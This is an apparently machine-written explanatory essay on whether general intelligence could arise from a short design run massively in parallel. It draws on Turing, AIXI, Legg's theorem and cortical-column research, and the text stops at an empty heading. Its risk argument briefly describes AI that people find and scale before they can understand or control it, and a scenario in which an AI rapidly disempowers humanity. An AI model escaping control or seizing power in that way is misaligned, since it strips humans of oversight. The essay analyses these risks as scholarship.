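# Whether general intelligence could rest on a simple architecture run massively in parallel, and what that implies for AI risk

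## The argument and the terms it uses

General intelligence, which humans have and chess programs lack, is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including ones a system's designers never had in mind. Researchers have disagreed since the first computers about how complex a system's initial design must be to produce it. Some think a simple design, repeated many times and left to learn, might produce the whole range of human ability. Others think a mind needs many specialized mechanisms that no simple design will produce.

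The disagreement is relevant to the risk from advanced AI. If a short design is enough for general intelligence, people trying out candidate designs might find it before anyone understands why it works, and whoever has it could scale it up quickly by adding computers. Some conclude that the search for designs needs supervision. This argument has no single founding text. Different authors supply different steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

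### Terms

An architecture is the fixed design of a system before it learns anything: its parts, the connections between them and the rule by which it learns. Learned content is what the system acquires from data or experience. The cognitive scientist Smolensky describes neural networks as large networks of simple computing elements that work in parallel, each calculating its own value from the values of its neighbours. Usually, an element multiplies each incoming value x by a number called a weight, w, adds up the products and passes on some function of the sum: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Training changes the weights, and Fodor and Pylyshyn observe in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that these are the network's only form of memory. The formula, the connections and the rule for changing weights therefore belong to the architecture, while the trained values of the weights are learned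 content.

A network's wiring can be described briefly even when the network has a very large number of weights. Suppose a network has 100 layers of 1,000 units, and every unit takes input from 1,000 others. That sentence specifies the wiring, but training must set 100 × 1,000 × 1,000, or 100 million, weights. Compute, the amount of calculation a system uses, depends on the number of weights. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. One pass through this network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 200 million FLOP, and training repeats such passes over a whole body of data.

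The control structure is the part of an architecture that routes information, chooses what to do next and directs learning. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) attributes this role in the human brain to the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that he compares to a computer's central processor.

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, the AI pioneer Minsky (1990) pointed out that even an apparently neutral architecture builds in an assumption about which things are similar. A network that treats neighbouring points of an image as related, for example, will learn some things easily and others badly, however simple its design.

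### Units, modules and whole agents

Parallel instantiation means running many copies of one design at once. The phrase covers three arrangements, and evidence about one often does not apply to the others.

The copies may be units inside one network, like those in the example above. A unit does almost nothing by itself. All units start from the same formula, and training gives each its own weights.

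The design may instead repeat whole modules, which are circuits of many units with their own internal structure. The cortex is the usual biological example. According to Cannell, the genome lays down cortical modules by a simple tiling procedure, so the primary visual area, with some 200 million neurons, need not start with a more complex design than any other module.

The copies may instead be whole agents. Anyone with one trained system and enough computers can run a thousand copies of it, each of which can work alone and starts with the same learned content as well as the same architecture. A thousand copies will get more work done than one, but they may or may not be able to do things that one copy could not do with more time. That question is separate from whether a larger network learns better than a smaller one.

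Repetition adds very little to the length of a design. Once a designer has specified one copy, the instruction to make N of them takes about log₂ N more bits, which is 20 bits for a million copies and 30 for a billion. Irregular wiring between the copies would take more bits to specify.

A parallel design does not require parallel hardware. A serial computer could step through the same network one unit at a time and reach the same result later. The delay mattered a good deal to Hillis (1988), who worked with the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, he guessed that humanlike performance would take about 10⁹ bits of storage, give or take a factor of a hundred, and memory access at about 10¹¹ bits per second. Conventional computers of the time managed 10⁶ to 10⁸ bits per second, at best a thousandth of the rate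 he thought necessary, while the Connection Machine reached roughly 10¹¹. His figures are guesses from sketchy data, as he admitted, but they show that parallel hardware can determine whether a design runs in useful time.

### Three hard cases

An ant colony runs many copies of a simple agent, and its foraging is better organised than anything a single ant does. No ant directs the others. The colony's traffic results from each ant following local rules, such as laying scent on the way home from food and following scent that others have laid. A control structure can therefore consist of rules that every part follows, rather than a separate component. The colony still lacks general intelligence, because it can do only a narrow range of things and more ants do not obviously widen that range. The colony also blurs the division between units and agents, because an ant is a unit of the colony but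 a whole agent when studied on its own.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a hypothetical machine now generally known as the giant lookup table. Programmers list every sensible hour-long conversation, and the machine finds an entry that matches the exchange so far and reads out the next line. Its control structure is very simple, but the list is enormous. If a conversation runs to 1,000 words, and only ten words would make sense at each point, the list needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers fix the entries before the machine runs, so the entries are part of its architecture, which is therefore far from simple.

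Whether a machine that looks up its answers in a table would be intelligent remains in dispute. Block held that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in intelligence, because of the processing behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The argument about risk can leave this open, since nobody could build the table. Hillis excluded it by requiring that the number of bits a system uses exceed the number its knowledge contains by no more than a constant factor, which rules out storing an answer to every question. The case matters here because it shows how little one can tell about a design from its simple control structure without counting everything that comes with it.

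A company of a thousand people also fails the test of simplicity, for a different reason. Its members share nearly the same brain design, though each has learned different things, and its offices and reporting lines can be described in a few pages. But its members had general intelligence before they joined, so a full specification of the company would have to specify a person too. The company can build an airliner, which no member could do alone. This is evidence of what complete agents gain by working together, but not of how simple an agent could be.

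### The seven premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The starting design is short: some architecture capable of general intelligence has a small description length, meaning that few bits specify it completely.
2. Most of the finished system's complexity comes from repetition and learning.
3. Ability grows as builders add units or copies.
4. Design search can find such a design. Design search is any process, human or automated, that proposes architectures, tests them and keeps those that work.
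5. People could find the design and scale it up before anyone understands it or can control it.
6. The risk from advanced AI is therefore higher.
7. Someone should therefore supervise the search, overseeing which designs people try, how they select among them and when they may scale them up.

Much of this is already in Turing (1950). He doubted that a machine would need more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. He estimated that sixty people could write that much in fifty years at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day. He proposed a quicker method, which was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Nobody would get the child machine right at once, so an experimenter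 would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose the next change instead of waiting for a helpful mutation.

That gives premises 1, 2 and 4, though tentatively. Turing called the small amount of mechanism a "hope", and he allowed for a rival plan in which the child machine starts with a complete system of logical inference. He also came close to premise 5 when he wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, yet may still predict its behaviour to some extent. He did not concede that the teacher would lose control of the machine.

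Hillis was drawn to the idea that intelligence might emerge from many simple parts, since people could then build a mind without first understanding one, but he complained that the word "emergence" is no guide to building one. In his own experiments, he used simulated evolution to breed programs for sorting numbers, with a population of hundreds of thousands over tens of thousands of generations, and obtained very efficient ones. He did not understand in detail how they worked, and he would have had little idea how to repair the simulation if it had failed. This is direct evidence that a search can produce working programs that the person running it does not understand. But success at sorting is unusually easy to measure, because anyone can check whether a list is in order, and no comparable check exists for general intelligence. Hillis also described a simulation that reproduces turbulence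 with crude particles on a grid, and added that its makers were physicists who knew which features of a fluid they had to keep.

Cannell proposed a modern version of the short-design view in 2015, in which a small initial learner acquires nearly all of its mental algorithms. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concluded from a similar picture of the brain that a simple, still undiscovered kind of learner could go from unimpressive to superhuman very fast.

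The best-known opponent is Minsky. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he accepted that a mind could be built from simple parts but rejected the idea of a single design. The book's prologue, reproduced in Durusau (2013), *The Society of the Mind*, describes building a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, an essay from the same book, he wrote that the power of intelligence stems from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". Minsky later estimated that the brain has thousands of specialised subsystems, which he attributed to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He also thought that the uniformity of massively parallel networks left them almost unable to do more than one thing at a time, because they had no adequate short-term memory.

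Minsky was judging the networks of 1990, and large networks now routinely do some of what he thought was beyond them, such as parsing sentences. His claim about the diversity of mechanisms in a mind is harder to dismiss. It could be true of adult minds even if premises 1 and 2 are also true, because a mind that began as a uniform learner could develop thousands of different mechanisms through learning.

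### Which steps follow

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and theory, neuroscience and experiments with machines can all count for or against them. Premise 5 is a forecast about the order of events. Premise 6 compares two risks, so the alternative has to be stated. The risk could be higher than if AI came from a complicated design, or higher than if it came from a design that its makers understood. Premise 7 is a policy recommendation, which no experiment could settle alone.

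Premise 6 does not follow from premise 1. A short design can be very hard to find. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, strings of 1,000 bits, so a search without good clues would never reach the right one. A short design might also need more compute than anyone has, or prove easier to understand than a long one, which would lower the risk. Cannell, for example, argued for a simple learner but later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, criticised the scenario in which an AI goes from one person's ability to a civilisation's within hours or days and then destroys or disempowers humanity. Premise 6 does not depend on premise 1 either, because an elaborate design that an automated search had assembled and nobody understood would also be worrying. Shortness matters mainly because it could make a working design easier to find and harder to keep secret.

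*Emergence and Control*, a little-noticed forum post by meanderingmoose (2020), gives the plainest statement of the step from simple designs to premise 5. Anyone can make a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river, but keeping it three centimetres across takes a mathematical model of the flow. Similarly, builders may learn how to connect artificial neurons and update the connections long before they can tell how the trained system represents a concept such as harm. The analogy makes this gap plausible but doesn't prove that it exists. meanderingmoose also concedes that people control one another through law, rewards and punishments, without access to anyone's neurons. Premise 5 therefore also requires that such indirect control would fail with these systems or come too late.

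The argument needs two more assumptions to reach its conclusion. A system that nobody controls is dangerous only if it has both the ability and some tendency to do serious harm, so premise 6 needs a reason to expect both. Premise 7 needs a reason to think that supervision would reduce the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. The earlier premises count both for and against premise 7. If the design is shorter and needs less compute, the case for supervising the search is stronger, but more people could also continue the search unsupervised.

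## What it means for an intelligent design to be simple

In Premise 1, a simple design is one with a short description. People also call a design simple when it is easy to find or when it runs on modest hardware, and a design can have any of these properties without the others. The combination of a safe is short and each guess is quick to test, but a thief may never find it. A chess program that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game is short and easy to write, but no computer could run it long enough to choose a first move. The argument about risk depends on a design having all three properties, because nobody can misuse a design that they cannot find or run.

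### Measuring the length of a description

The standard measure of shortness is Kolmogorov complexity. Choose a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the complexity of a string of bits x as the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. A string of a million ones has a very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A design for an AI system also has a complexity, because it can be written out as code, which is a string.

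No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. A 500-bit program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most 500, but no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. This makes premise 1 easier to confirm than to refute, because one generally intelligent short program would settle it, however many others had failed.

K also depends on the choice of U, but the values for two universal computers never differ by more than about the length of a fixed program that lets one imitate the other. That length hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but for a design of 300 bits it could be larger than the design itself.

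### Rule 110

An elementary cellular automaton shows how much a tiny rule can do when many cells follow it at once. It is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update together. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so eight bits specify the rule. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains how the physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered these rules. The new values for the patterns 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, in that order, form a binary number, which is the rule's number. For example, Rule 110 is 01101110 in binary.

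Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the same rule in words. A 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1. A 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Everything else stays as it is. From a single 1, the first few rows are:

```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
```

When Rule 110 runs on a wide row with a random start, a regular background appears, and small patterns travel across it and collide. *Computation and Universality* (2013) calls the travelling patterns gliders, and Cook called the background "ether". Cook used such patterns to prove that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that his proof uses an intermediate machine, the cyclic tag system, which keeps deleting symbols from the front of a string and adding others at the end. Rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag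 system that can itself imitate a universal computer.

Rule 110 takes only eight bits to specify, but with enough cells it can run any program, including an intelligent one if such a program exists. The program still has to be supplied, and Cook's construction encodes it in the starting row, as a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side. Building a mind in Rule 110 would require specifying that row, and its bits would count towards the design just as the entries of Block's lookup table do. Rule 110 is therefore good evidence that the parts of an intelligent system could be trivially simple, but no evidence that the whole design could be.

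Imitating a computer in Rule 110 also takes more time than the original computation. Neary and Woods proved that the increase need only be polynomial, not exponential as researchers first believed, but it can still be large. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) describes tiny machines that work by running Rule 110, and they need time of order t⁴ log² t to imitate t steps of an ordinary Turing machine. Doubling the length of the computation therefore multiplies the time needed by more than sixteen.

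### Solomonoff induction

Rule 110 does not learn. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, is about learning alone, and it is nearly as short. Suppose someone has seen a string of bits x and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced x and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so that every extra bit of length halves the weight. The total weight behind x is

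ξ(x) = Σ { p : U(p) begins with x } 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the braces show what the sum runs over. This is also the probability that U would print x if its program came from tossing a coin. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then ξ(x1) divided by ξ(x), with a small correction because the weights do not add up to exactly one. If only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits that continues with 0 and one of 13 bits that continues with 1, the odds are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, in favour of 0. Each new bit eliminates the programs that got it wrong.

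The method learns quickly. Its error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Hutter shows that for a sequence with complexity K, the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most ½ ln 2 × K. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the total is at most about 347. Each time the method gives the true bit a probability below one half, it adds more than a quarter to this total, so it does this fewer than 1,400 times.

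No computer can carry out this method. The sum needs every program whose output begins with x, but some programs run forever without printing enough to tell, and no general procedure identifies them. One can approach ξ from below by running more programs for longer, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls semi-computability, but one never knows how close the approximation is. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), no computable substitute behaves the same way in the long run either.

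### AIXI

Hutter extended this from prediction to action. His agent AIXI receives an observation o and a numerical reward r after each action a, and it has a lifetime of m steps. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step k it takes the action

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

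The line is easiest to read from the right.

- Each q is a program that might be the environment. Given a list of actions, it outputs a list of observations and rewards. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output one particular list, and programs that conflict with what has already happened drop out. This is Solomonoff's method with actions added.
- The bracket is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life, if events follow that list.
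- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action for that point. The arg max at the front returns the best action to take now.

Hutter argues that his AIXI agent is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though closer to a definition than to an algorithm. He has proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in some. Very short formulas, such as repeatedly replacing z by z² + c, can produce chaos and fractals, so he sees no reason in advance to rule out a short description of ideal rational behaviour.

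AIXI is incomputable because it relies on Solomonoff's method. Premise 1 is about designs that somebody could build, so the more relevant design is AIXItl, a computable version that Hutter also described. It first goes through all possible proofs up to a chosen length, looking for programs whose estimates of their own future reward are provably never too high. It keeps those of at most l bits, runs each for at most t steps per cycle, and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. By Hutter's measure, it is at least as intelligent as any program within those limits that has such a proof. The program for AIXItl is very short, because its length grows only with the logarithms of the limits. But its running time per cycle is of order 2^l × t, and if l is 1,000 bits, which is a small program, the factor 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. The initial search through the proofs takes even longer.

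This makes premise 1 almost trivial if it means only that some short program is generally intelligent. If some program of moderate size and speed is generally intelligent and can prove that its promises are sound, then a very short program that tries every possibility is generally intelligent too. That program poses no risk, because nobody could run it. Premise 1 bears on risk only if it means that some design is both short and practical to run, and AIXI is not evidence for that.

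Hutter partly agrees with the sceptics. In theory, he rejects the common belief that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but in practice he thinks builders should supply special-purpose methods from the start to reduce the computation. He also takes seriously the possibility that human reasoning is guided by information that evolution gathered through a huge amount of computation, and that no short algorithm could recover in reasonable time. The approximations that people have run were modest. The best one in 2011 learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

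### The cost of finding a short design

Even a design that is short and practical to run might be too hard to find. Suppose that exactly one string of 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of text, specifies a generally intelligent system, and that testing a wrong string doesn't reveal how close it is to the right one. A blind search may then need up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, trials, and half as many on average. At a billion billion trials a second, the full search would take about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, compared with the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

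Cleverer scheduling does not help much. Levin search, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, divides its time among all candidate programs, giving shorter ones more, so it never gets stuck on a program that runs forever. It is optimal in a technical sense, but Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, calculates that finding a solution of about 400 bits would take about 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long as running it.

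Both calculations assume that only one design works and that the search for it is blind, but neither has to be true. Many designs may work. If a fraction f of all strings works, a blind search needs about 1/f trials on average, however long the strings are. For example, if only 20 of the 300 bits matter and the others can take any value, then 2²⁸⁰ designs work and the search takes about 2²⁰ trials, or a million. Nobody knows what f is for general intelligence.

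Failed trials may also help guide the search. Suppose the 300 bits fall into 30 blocks of ten, and a test shows whether each block is right, regardless of the others. The search can then settle one block at a time, which takes at most 30 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720 trials. Real designs can rarely be searched this way, because a change to one part often helps only after a change to another. Still, a learner that partly works usually scores better than one that doesn't work at all, and automated search depends on this difference.

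Earlier discoveries also shorten the search. In Özkural's analysis, if two solutions share b bits of information, finding the first can speed up the search for the second by a factor of up to 2^b. A 300-bit design that shares 270 bits with things people already know would leave 30 bits to find, or about a billion trials. When he tested the idea on six small programming problems, his system solved them in 245 seconds by reusing pieces of its earlier solutions, compared with 7,150 seconds without reuse. For example, it computed a fourth power by defining squaring and applying it twice, a solution it found 272 times faster than without reuse. These toy problems do not show that people already know the pieces of a general intelligence, but they do show that 2³⁰⁰ trials would be a misleading estimate if people did.

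The difficulty of finding a design depends not only on the number of trials but also on how long each one takes, since a learner has to be trained before it can be judged. A million trials of a week each would take over 19,000 years if run one after another. Designs that need little compute to run can be tested faster, so they are easier to find.

### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor is short and completely general, but incomputable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that, in one precise sense, no computable predictor can be both short and general.

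In his definitions a predictor is a program p that takes any finite string of bits and always stops with a guess at the next bit. It can learn to predict an infinite sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Let Cₙ be the set of all sequences that some program of at most n bits can generate. The theorem is:

If p can learn to predict every sequence in Cₙ, then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. The predictor may use as much time, memory and data as it likes. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a 10,000-bit program must therefore be about 10,000 bits long itself, or longer.

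The proof constructs an infinite sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it, so p is wrong every time. A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping its predictions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence in Cₙ. The constructed sequence must then lie outside Cₙ, which means its complexity is more than n, so K(p) + c > n.

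Legg also showed that a predictor need not be much longer than this, by constructing one of roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits that can learn every sequence in Cₙ. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the data. It must be given the number of these programs that print forever, which it uses to determine when to stop waiting for the others. That number takes about n bits to write down, and no amount of data from the sequence would reveal it.

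Random guessing doesn't help p, because the generator can always write the bit to which p assigns the lower probability, which leaves p no better than chance. The result also applies to agents like AIXI that act for rewards, because they have to predict the rewards. Training a short learner on other material can turn it into a long predictor, but the information in that material then counts towards the complexity of the trained system.

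Legg drew a further conclusion that bears on premise 5. In any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is some m such that, for every n above m, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns everything in Cₙ, even when it does. He put m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system. He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This somewhat supports the idea that people will find powerful designs by trial before they can derive them. The support is limited because engineers can understand a system quite well without a proof that it learns every sequence in an enormous class.

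### Whether the worst case matters

General intelligence, as defined here, covers a very wide range of tasks, but not every possible one. People would also fail Legg's test, because a machine that could perfectly predict someone's guesses could write a sequence that the person always got wrong. Nobody would conclude from this that the person lacked general intelligence. The theorem rules out a short design that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity, but it doesn't rule out one that can learn most of what people can.

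Several of Legg's own results support this reply. A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however irregular its beginning. He also constructed a predictor of fixed size that learns every sequence whose nth bit, once n is large enough, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. The sequences it cannot learn are, in his words, "practically impossible to compute". If the data people encounter come from processes that need only a reasonable amount of computation, one short predictor can learn to predict all of it.

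That predictor, like AIXItl, needs far too much computation. To guess the bit after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. Limiting the running time brings the original problem back. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, because flipping a predicted bit takes almost no computation. A predictor that is both short and fast therefore fails on some sequence that a program nearly as short and fast can generate. Defenders of short designs have to argue that the world seldom contains a copy of the predictor wired up to contradict it, not just that the hard sequences take too much computation to occur. This is plausible for weather or grammar, but less so for contests between agents that model one another. On balance, the reply successfully defends premise 1 but offers no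 positive evidence for it.

The no-free-lunch theorems raise a similar worry about averages. They show that if every possible problem counts equally, no learning method beats any other on examples it has not seen. Suppose a learner sees two bits and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible three-bit sequences, each starting pair appears in two, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any rule the learner follows is right in exactly four of the eight.

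*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues against giving every problem equal weight. Nearly all possible problems are patternless, so an equally weighted average is mostly an average over noise. The paper gives more weight to structured problems, without favouring any one kind of structure. A contributor to the online discussion *Embedded World-Models* compares this to file compression. No program can shorten every file, but people can still compress photographs and recordings because these do not look like noise.

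The no-free-lunch theorems still show that a learner needs some built-in bias, much as Minsky said of networks and similarity. But they set no minimum on how many bits the bias takes. Solomonoff's preference for short programs, for example, is a bias that can be stated in one line. The theorems don't address whether so short a bias is also enough for a learner with an ordinary amount of compute, which is an empirical question.

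### Simplicity of form

Michael Timothy Bennett doubts that simplicity is what makes learners succeed. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that simplicity is a property of a statement's form, while generalisation (getting new cases right) is a property of its function (what it rules in and out). How simple a statement looks depends on the language. "The light is red and the road is wet" combines two terms in English, but a language could have one word for that combination. The statement would then be shorter but cover the same cases. Bennett proves more generally that if the vocabulary contains a term for every possible fact, every rule of behaviour can be written as a single term, so a preference for short rules cannot help anyone to learn.

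In Bennett's account, weakness is what helps a rule generalise. A rule is weak if it allows many possible outcomes, so that it adds no constraints beyond those the task requires. In his earlier experiments, choosing the weakest rule that fitted the examples gave a generalisation rate 110 to 500 per cent better than choosing the shortest. Short rules often do well in practice because useful vocabularies make weak rules short. For example, if the only words available are "red" and "wet", "red" is shorter than "red and wet" and also covers more cases. Bennett thinks that natural selection and human engineers both favour such vocabularies, which would make the link between simplicity and success a side effect.

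His proofs assume that all tasks in his formal scheme are equally likely. Critics of the no-free-lunch theorems reject a similar assumption, and if some tasks are in fact more likely than others, shortness in a well-chosen language might be informative after all. His argument is also about the rules a learner adopts, not the learner itself, which is the subject of premise 1, so it doesn't show that a generally intelligent design must be long.

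The length of a design means little until someone specifies the language it is written in. Bennett cites a result by Jan Leike that shows the same problem for AIXI, which ranks as the most intelligent agent only if the ranking uses the same universal computer as AIXI does. Özkural met the problem in practice when he let his system write programs in Scheme, a high-level language, instead of in machine code. He admitted that much intelligence is already present in such a language. The same caution applies to the length of a genome, which does nothing without a cell to read it, and to the short code of a large neural network, which depends on large libraries that other people wrote.

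## What the human brain shows

AIXI is short but impossible to run. The human brain is a better test of whether a practical design can be short, because it is a working system and nobody disputes that it has general intelligence. People who think the brain's design is short rely mainly on three arguments. The cortex, the folded outer layer on which perception, planning and language depend, seems to consist of one circuit repeated many times. The genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring connection by connection. And the human line split from the chimpanzee line too recently for much new machinery to have evolved.

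### One circuit, many copies

In the mid-1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells directly above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus, but when he moved sideways, the response changed abruptly about every half millimetre. He called these vertical groups columns. By 1978 he had proposed that every part of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, processes its input in much the same way. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, whether an area handles sight or hearing depends on what it is connected to.

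Mountcastle's smallest repeated unit was the minicolumn, a thin column of about 100 neurons running through the thickness of the cortex. A neocortex of 20 billion neurons would have 200 million minicolumns. Other estimates are nearer 100 million, and some go as low as 20 million. Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur turned brain theorist, counts a larger unit and puts the number at 150,000. The disagreement hardly affects the length of the design, because specifying how many times to repeat a unit takes few bits. But it suggests that the tissue has no obvious unit to count.

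In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins proposed that every column learns models of whole objects. Suppose someone touches a cup with three fingers. Each finger sends input to different columns, which combine what the finger feels with an estimate of its position on the object to narrow down what the object could be. Long-range connections then pool these partial results, and the person recognises the cup sooner than with one finger. If this is right, each module of the cortex is a small learner. The proposal remains mainly a theory, though, and it depends on columns doing the same thing throughout the cortex.

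Mountcastle himself claimed less than this in his later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997). He wrote that modules within one large region have a basic similarity, but modules in different regions may differ in their cells, connections and way of processing signals.

Haueis and Margulies (2026) go further in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* and argue that seventy years of research have failed to establish the column as the cortex's building block. Electrical responses change abruptly between columns, but stained tissue shows no boundary there, and 90 per cent of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the minicolumn. Many areas are not columnar. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of sound features often cover only some of the layers. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond to lines at particular angles, but these cells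 do not form columns as they do in many other mammals. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate signals from the two eyes, and others had them in only part of the visual cortex, although their vision was intact.

This is a serious problem for Hawkins's theory as he states it, but less of a problem for premise 1. A short design needs only a short rule for connecting cells, not discrete blocks. Haueis and Margulies discuss the canonical microcircuit as a possible replacement for the column. It specifies which types of neuron in each layer connect to which others, but sets no boundaries around the circuit. Signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, enter the middle layer. From there they pass to the upper layers, which exchange signals with a deeper layer that also sends output to regions below the cortex. Researchers derived this diagram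 from the visual cortex of cats, and it is not yet known whether it holds for all mammals. *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024*, a 2026 review of recordings from surgically removed human tissue, reports both similarities and differences between human and rodent cortex. It also leaves open whether the connection patterns of the upper layers continue in the deeper ones.

Areas of the human cortex also differ, but partly in a regular way. *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization*, published in 2025, scored each area by how much it differs from the others. The primary sensory and motor areas scored highest, and the paralimbic areas, which adjoin the systems for emotion and memory, scored lowest. The scores followed a gradient in the cortex's microscopic structure, with a correlation of −0.61. A gradient takes few bits to specify, because one rule with a setting that varies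 across the cortex can replace a separate design for each area. But a correlation of that size leaves much of the variation unexplained, so the evidence best fits a common plan with local modifications, and we don't know how many bits those modifications take to specify.

### Rewired ferrets and blind echolocators

If an area's function depends on its inputs, changing the inputs should change the function. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues tested this in ferrets, which are born with their visual pathways still growing. They cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus in newborn animals. Fibres from the eye grew into that region, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. In the adult animals, many auditory cortex cells responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. Cells with similar preferences lay close together, though their arrangement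 was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could see with the rewired auditory cortex. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere, then trained the ferrets through the normal hemisphere to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light. When they showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could detect, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights, even though the signal came through the auditory cortex. Their vision through this cortex was less sharp than normal.

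In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell treats these experiments as major evidence for a single cortical learning algorithm, and suggests that the poorer vision may be a side effect of crude surgery. Innate differences between the two areas could also explain it, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also only swapped one sensory area for another, and visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring to begin with, so the result doesn't show that the same tissue could have learned to plan or to speak.

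Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011, Thaler and colleagues recorded the clicks and echoes of two such men and played the recordings back to them in a brain scanner. The recordings produced more activity in what would normally be visual cortex than similar recordings without echoes. Cannell considers this especially important because echolocation requires quick coordination between movement and hearing, and evolution cannot have prepared the human visual cortex for it. But the study had only two expert participants, and a scan can show that a region is active without showing that the task depends on it. Echolocation, like vision, is a spatial task, so the region may have kept an innate bias towards spatial processing and changed only its source of data.

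A reader of Cannell's essay objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can cause a specific and lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replied, correctly, that damage to hardware also destroys the software stored there, so the disability would occur whether the skill was innate or learned. His reply doesn't explain why the layout is so regular, but the reason may be that the fibres from the eye, the ear and the skin arrive in the same places in everyone.

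Work on newborns complicates both positions. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*, from 2025, found that newborns already have distinguishable cortical areas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that areas form only through years of experience. But the exact arrangement varied between babies and was no more consistent in the sensory and motor regions than elsewhere. Genes therefore seem to set a rough layout early without fixing the position of each area.

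### The router

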